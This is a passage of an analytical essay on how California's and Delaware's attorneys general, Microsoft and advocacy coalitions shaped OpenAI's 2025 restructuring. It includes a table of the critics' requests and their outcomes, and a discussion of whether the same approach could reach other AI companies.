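Microsoft could block the restructuring too. When OpenAI announced the new plan in May, Altman wrote that the company still had to work out the details with the two states and Microsoft. Microsoft agreed to new terms in October. Its stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested, and it keeps a 20 percent share of OpenAI's revenue until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI. It also gained rights to models that reach AGI.

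Microsoft's bargaining power therefore explains why the critics lost on ownership of AGI. Not for Private Gain had asked that AGI belong to the nonprofit, but the attorneys general could have secured that only by upsetting a deal that OpenAI needed to close.

OpenAI also had bargaining power. Its executives told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California, and its spending commitments had become important to the wider economy. Lovely thought the restructuring was ultimately a political question for two elected officials. They had strong legal grounds to demand changes but also had reasons to avoid a long fight with one of the most valuable companies in the country.

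### Requests and results

The table compares what the critics asked the attorneys general for with the outcome in October 2025.

| Request | Who asked | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the December 2024 plan | Both coalitions | Granted | OpenAI replaced it in May 2025 |
| Oversee the changes to the board and its powers | Not for Private Gain | Granted | Regular meetings, public reports and notice of major changes |
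| Keep the nonprofit in control of the business | Not for Private Gain | Partly granted | It appoints directors and can halt models, but no longer manages the company |
| Put the mission first in every decision | Not for Private Gain | Partly granted | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Let the nonprofit dismiss the PBC's directors and executives | Not for Private Gain | Partly granted | Directors only |
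| Keep the stop-and-assist promise | Not for Private Gain | Partly granted | In the published Charter, but not in the PBC's certificate |
| Require a majority of directors with no personal interest in the business | Not for Private Gain | Partly granted | The PBC's board judges who is independent |
| Give the nonprofit's board staff, a budget and information | Not for Private Gain | Partly granted | It can use the PBC's staff and information, with no guaranteed staff of its own |
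| Establish the full value of the charity's assets | San Francisco Foundation's coalition | Partly granted | Delaware's financial adviser reviewed the deal, but the state published no valuation |
| Keep the profit caps | Not for Private Gain | Refused | The nonprofit received a 26 percent stake and a warrant instead |
| Reserve AGI for the nonprofit | Not for Private Gain | Refused | The PBC can sell it |
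| Remove directors who undermined the decision to restructure | Not for Private Gain | Refused | Neither state required any removals |
| Sue OpenAI | San Francisco Foundation's coalition | Refused | Both states agreed not to object |
| Move the assets to independent charities | San Francisco Foundation's coalition and Public Citizen | Refused | The assets stayed with OpenAI's nonprofit |
| Dissolve the nonprofit | Public Citizen | Refused | It continues as the OpenAI Foundation |

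The safety groups did much better than the groups that wanted the money to go to independent charities. One reason may be that OpenAI could grant the safety groups' requests and still close the deal. Moving $130 billion to independent charities would have taken a quarter of the company away from people OpenAI had chosen. The foundations seeking this transfer never had a fallback request that OpenAI could easily accept. Not for Private Gain offered one in May 2025, when it set aside the profit caps and ownership of AGI to focus on an enforceable duty to the mission.

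The opposition's requests did not necessarily cause the concessions that matched them. The two states had their own lawyers, who might have sought the same terms independently, and some of the partly granted requests are ordinary good practice for large companies. Most listed American companies must have a majority of independent directors, for example, so OpenAI might have adopted that rule anyway before going public.

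### Who gives credit to whom

The participants mostly credit themselves. Jennings's office wrote that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. In the October announcement, Jennings thanked Bonta and his staff for their part in "a long and intensive negotiation" and did not mention any outside group. She had reason to present the result as the states' work, but she also knew what had happened in the meetings.

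Taylor, OpenAI's chair, attributed the May decision to "civic leaders" and to talks with the attorneys general. In October, he told Fortune that OpenAI had made several changes as a result of constructive dialogue with the two offices. OpenAI had an interest in attributing its concessions to friendly discussion, since that sounds better to investors than conceding under threat of legal action.

The "civic leaders" Taylor meant could have been OpenAI's critics, its advisers or both. OpenAI's lawyers used the phrase in their letter ten days later for the coalition that had petitioned Bonta, but also for people who "share its vision". OpenAI had named its own nonprofit commission, which included labor and foundation leaders, on 15 April.

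Not for Private Gain shared the credit most widely. In November 2025 it thanked the people who had signed its April letter, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, the former employees and both attorneys general. It called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, but still thought the restructuring conflicted with OpenAI's charitable mission. Todor Markov, the former employee who had criticized Altman in court, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected.

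OpenAI, the safety groups and Bonta had reasons not to credit Musk publicly, and none of them did. OpenAI was suing him, the safety groups wanted to keep their distance, and Bonta had decided that Musk's lawsuit did not serve the public interest. Musk's bid may therefore have affected OpenAI's plan more than their statements suggest.

### Confrontation or quiet engagement

Advocates draw different lessons about strategy from the episode. Tyler Whitmer, who helped lead Not for Private Gain, argued in a November 2025 interview that public advocacy gave the attorneys general the "courage of their convictions" against a much richer opponent. Orson Aguilar of EyesOnOpenAI took a harder line in 2026, urging Bonta to make the nonprofit's board truly independent. "OpenAI certainly isn't going to take that step on its own," he said in the group's press release.

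The opposite view is that critics could have won as much by talking to OpenAI privately, without the staff time, legal worry and insurance that opposition involved. The clearest public support for this view comes from OpenAI. Taylor credited dialogue for the changes, and OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in May 2025 that it was not worth arguing about the limits of his authority during a period of "productive cooperation". Bonta also seems to have found it useful to talk to Altman about children's safety.

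But those conversations were with officials who could take OpenAI to court, so they do not show what a charity could get just by asking. The San Francisco Foundation got no answers to its questions when it met OpenAI's representatives, and Common Sense Media got OpenAI to agree to a joint ballot measure only after proposing one of its own.

A member of OpenAI's nonprofit commission, an employee or an investor could also have privately persuaded the board to keep the nonprofit in control, without the public knowing. The strongest evidence for this is that OpenAI announced its change of plan three weeks after naming the commission, but the commission's job was to advise on charitable work, not on who should control the company.

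Separating legal pressure from publicity resolves some of the disagreement. There is strong evidence that the concessions depended on someone with legal power over OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that they depended on a public campaign. Not for Private Gain could have gone to the attorneys general without being published, and their lawyers would have had the same arguments. Publicity could still have mattered because both attorneys general are elected, and approving a deal that Nobel laureates and former employees had condemned was politically risky.

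Lovely thought that pressure had limits. In his view, the law required OpenAI to show that the restructuring would advance its mission, and the attorneys general had the power to block the restructuring but "chose not to use it". He wrote that it had always been hard to imagine OpenAI and its investors not getting their way. But he called the new protections modest but meaningful, so he thought the opposition had achieved something.

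Robert Weissman of Public Citizen was more pessimistic, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit company. If he was right, it would hardly matter who won the concessions. Kolter later testified that the safety committee had twice asked OpenAI to delay a model, which is some evidence against this view.

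### Did the fight help Musk?

OpenAI has argued since 2025 that opposition to its plans benefits its competitors. Its lawyers told Bonta that the foundations' legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". In April 2026, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that Musk had repeatedly tried "to wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain", according to Bloomberg Law. Kwon linked Musk's attempts to the effort to block the restructuring, but he was not writing about the charities.

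Musk's side also tried to benefit from the critics. After Bonta refused to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, Musk's lawyer said that a coalition of labor and charitable groups and former OpenAI employees had joined Musk in urging a stop to the conversion, as Tong reported. But the coalition had petitioned Bonta on its own, and most of the safety groups had tried to avoid association with Musk.

The practical benefit to Musk was small. There is no evidence that either outside brief helped him in court, and he lost his case. His company xAI competes with OpenAI, so a long delay in OpenAI's funding would have helped xAI. But OpenAI closed the restructuring two months before its deadline and then raised $122 billion. The critics gave Musk a talking point and lost some of their own credibility.

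The episode may also have made OpenAI staff trust the critics less, but there is little evidence either way. Some employees told Lovely they were happy the nonprofit would stay in control, which was the result the critics had campaigned for.

OpenAI would very likely have had to concede some form of nonprofit control to the attorneys general even without the coalitions. The safety groups' letters more likely than not affected the Charter term and the mission-only rule, which the states might otherwise have written more weakly or left out. There is no good evidence that the letters increased the nonprofit's financial stake or gave the committee its power to halt models. Dated drafts of the terms would settle much of this, because they would show whether the rule on safety decisions was under discussion before 12 May 2025.

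### AI companies with no charity to protect

The same approach would be hard to use against most other AI companies. Bonta and Jennings could demand changes because a charity controlled OpenAI and its purpose, and because OpenAI wanted a transaction they could challenge. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation without a charity in control, and xAI, Google and Meta are ordinary companies. OpenAI's lawyers described xAI as a Nevada corporation based in Texas, so neither attorney general would have been an obvious overseer even if xAI had been a charity.

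At a public benefit corporation that no charity controls, only shareholders can sue over the public benefit, so an attorney general would have no direct say in how the directors weighed that benefit against profit. Officials also have no deadline to use as leverage if a company never asks them to approve a restructuring.

Consumer protection law applies to these companies. Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, which he could also use against a company that had never been a charity. Under those laws, he can respond to harm and misleading statements, and a court could order a company to change how it tests its models. He would not normally be able to decide who appoints its directors or whose interests the directors must serve.

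Other companies could copy the mission-only rule more easily. Delaware allowed OpenAI to put it in the PBC's certificate, so another Delaware PBC could presumably adopt the same wording. An advocate who wanted the rule at Anthropic, for example, would have to persuade the company and its shareholders to accept it or a legislature to require it, and would still need someone able and willing to enforce it.
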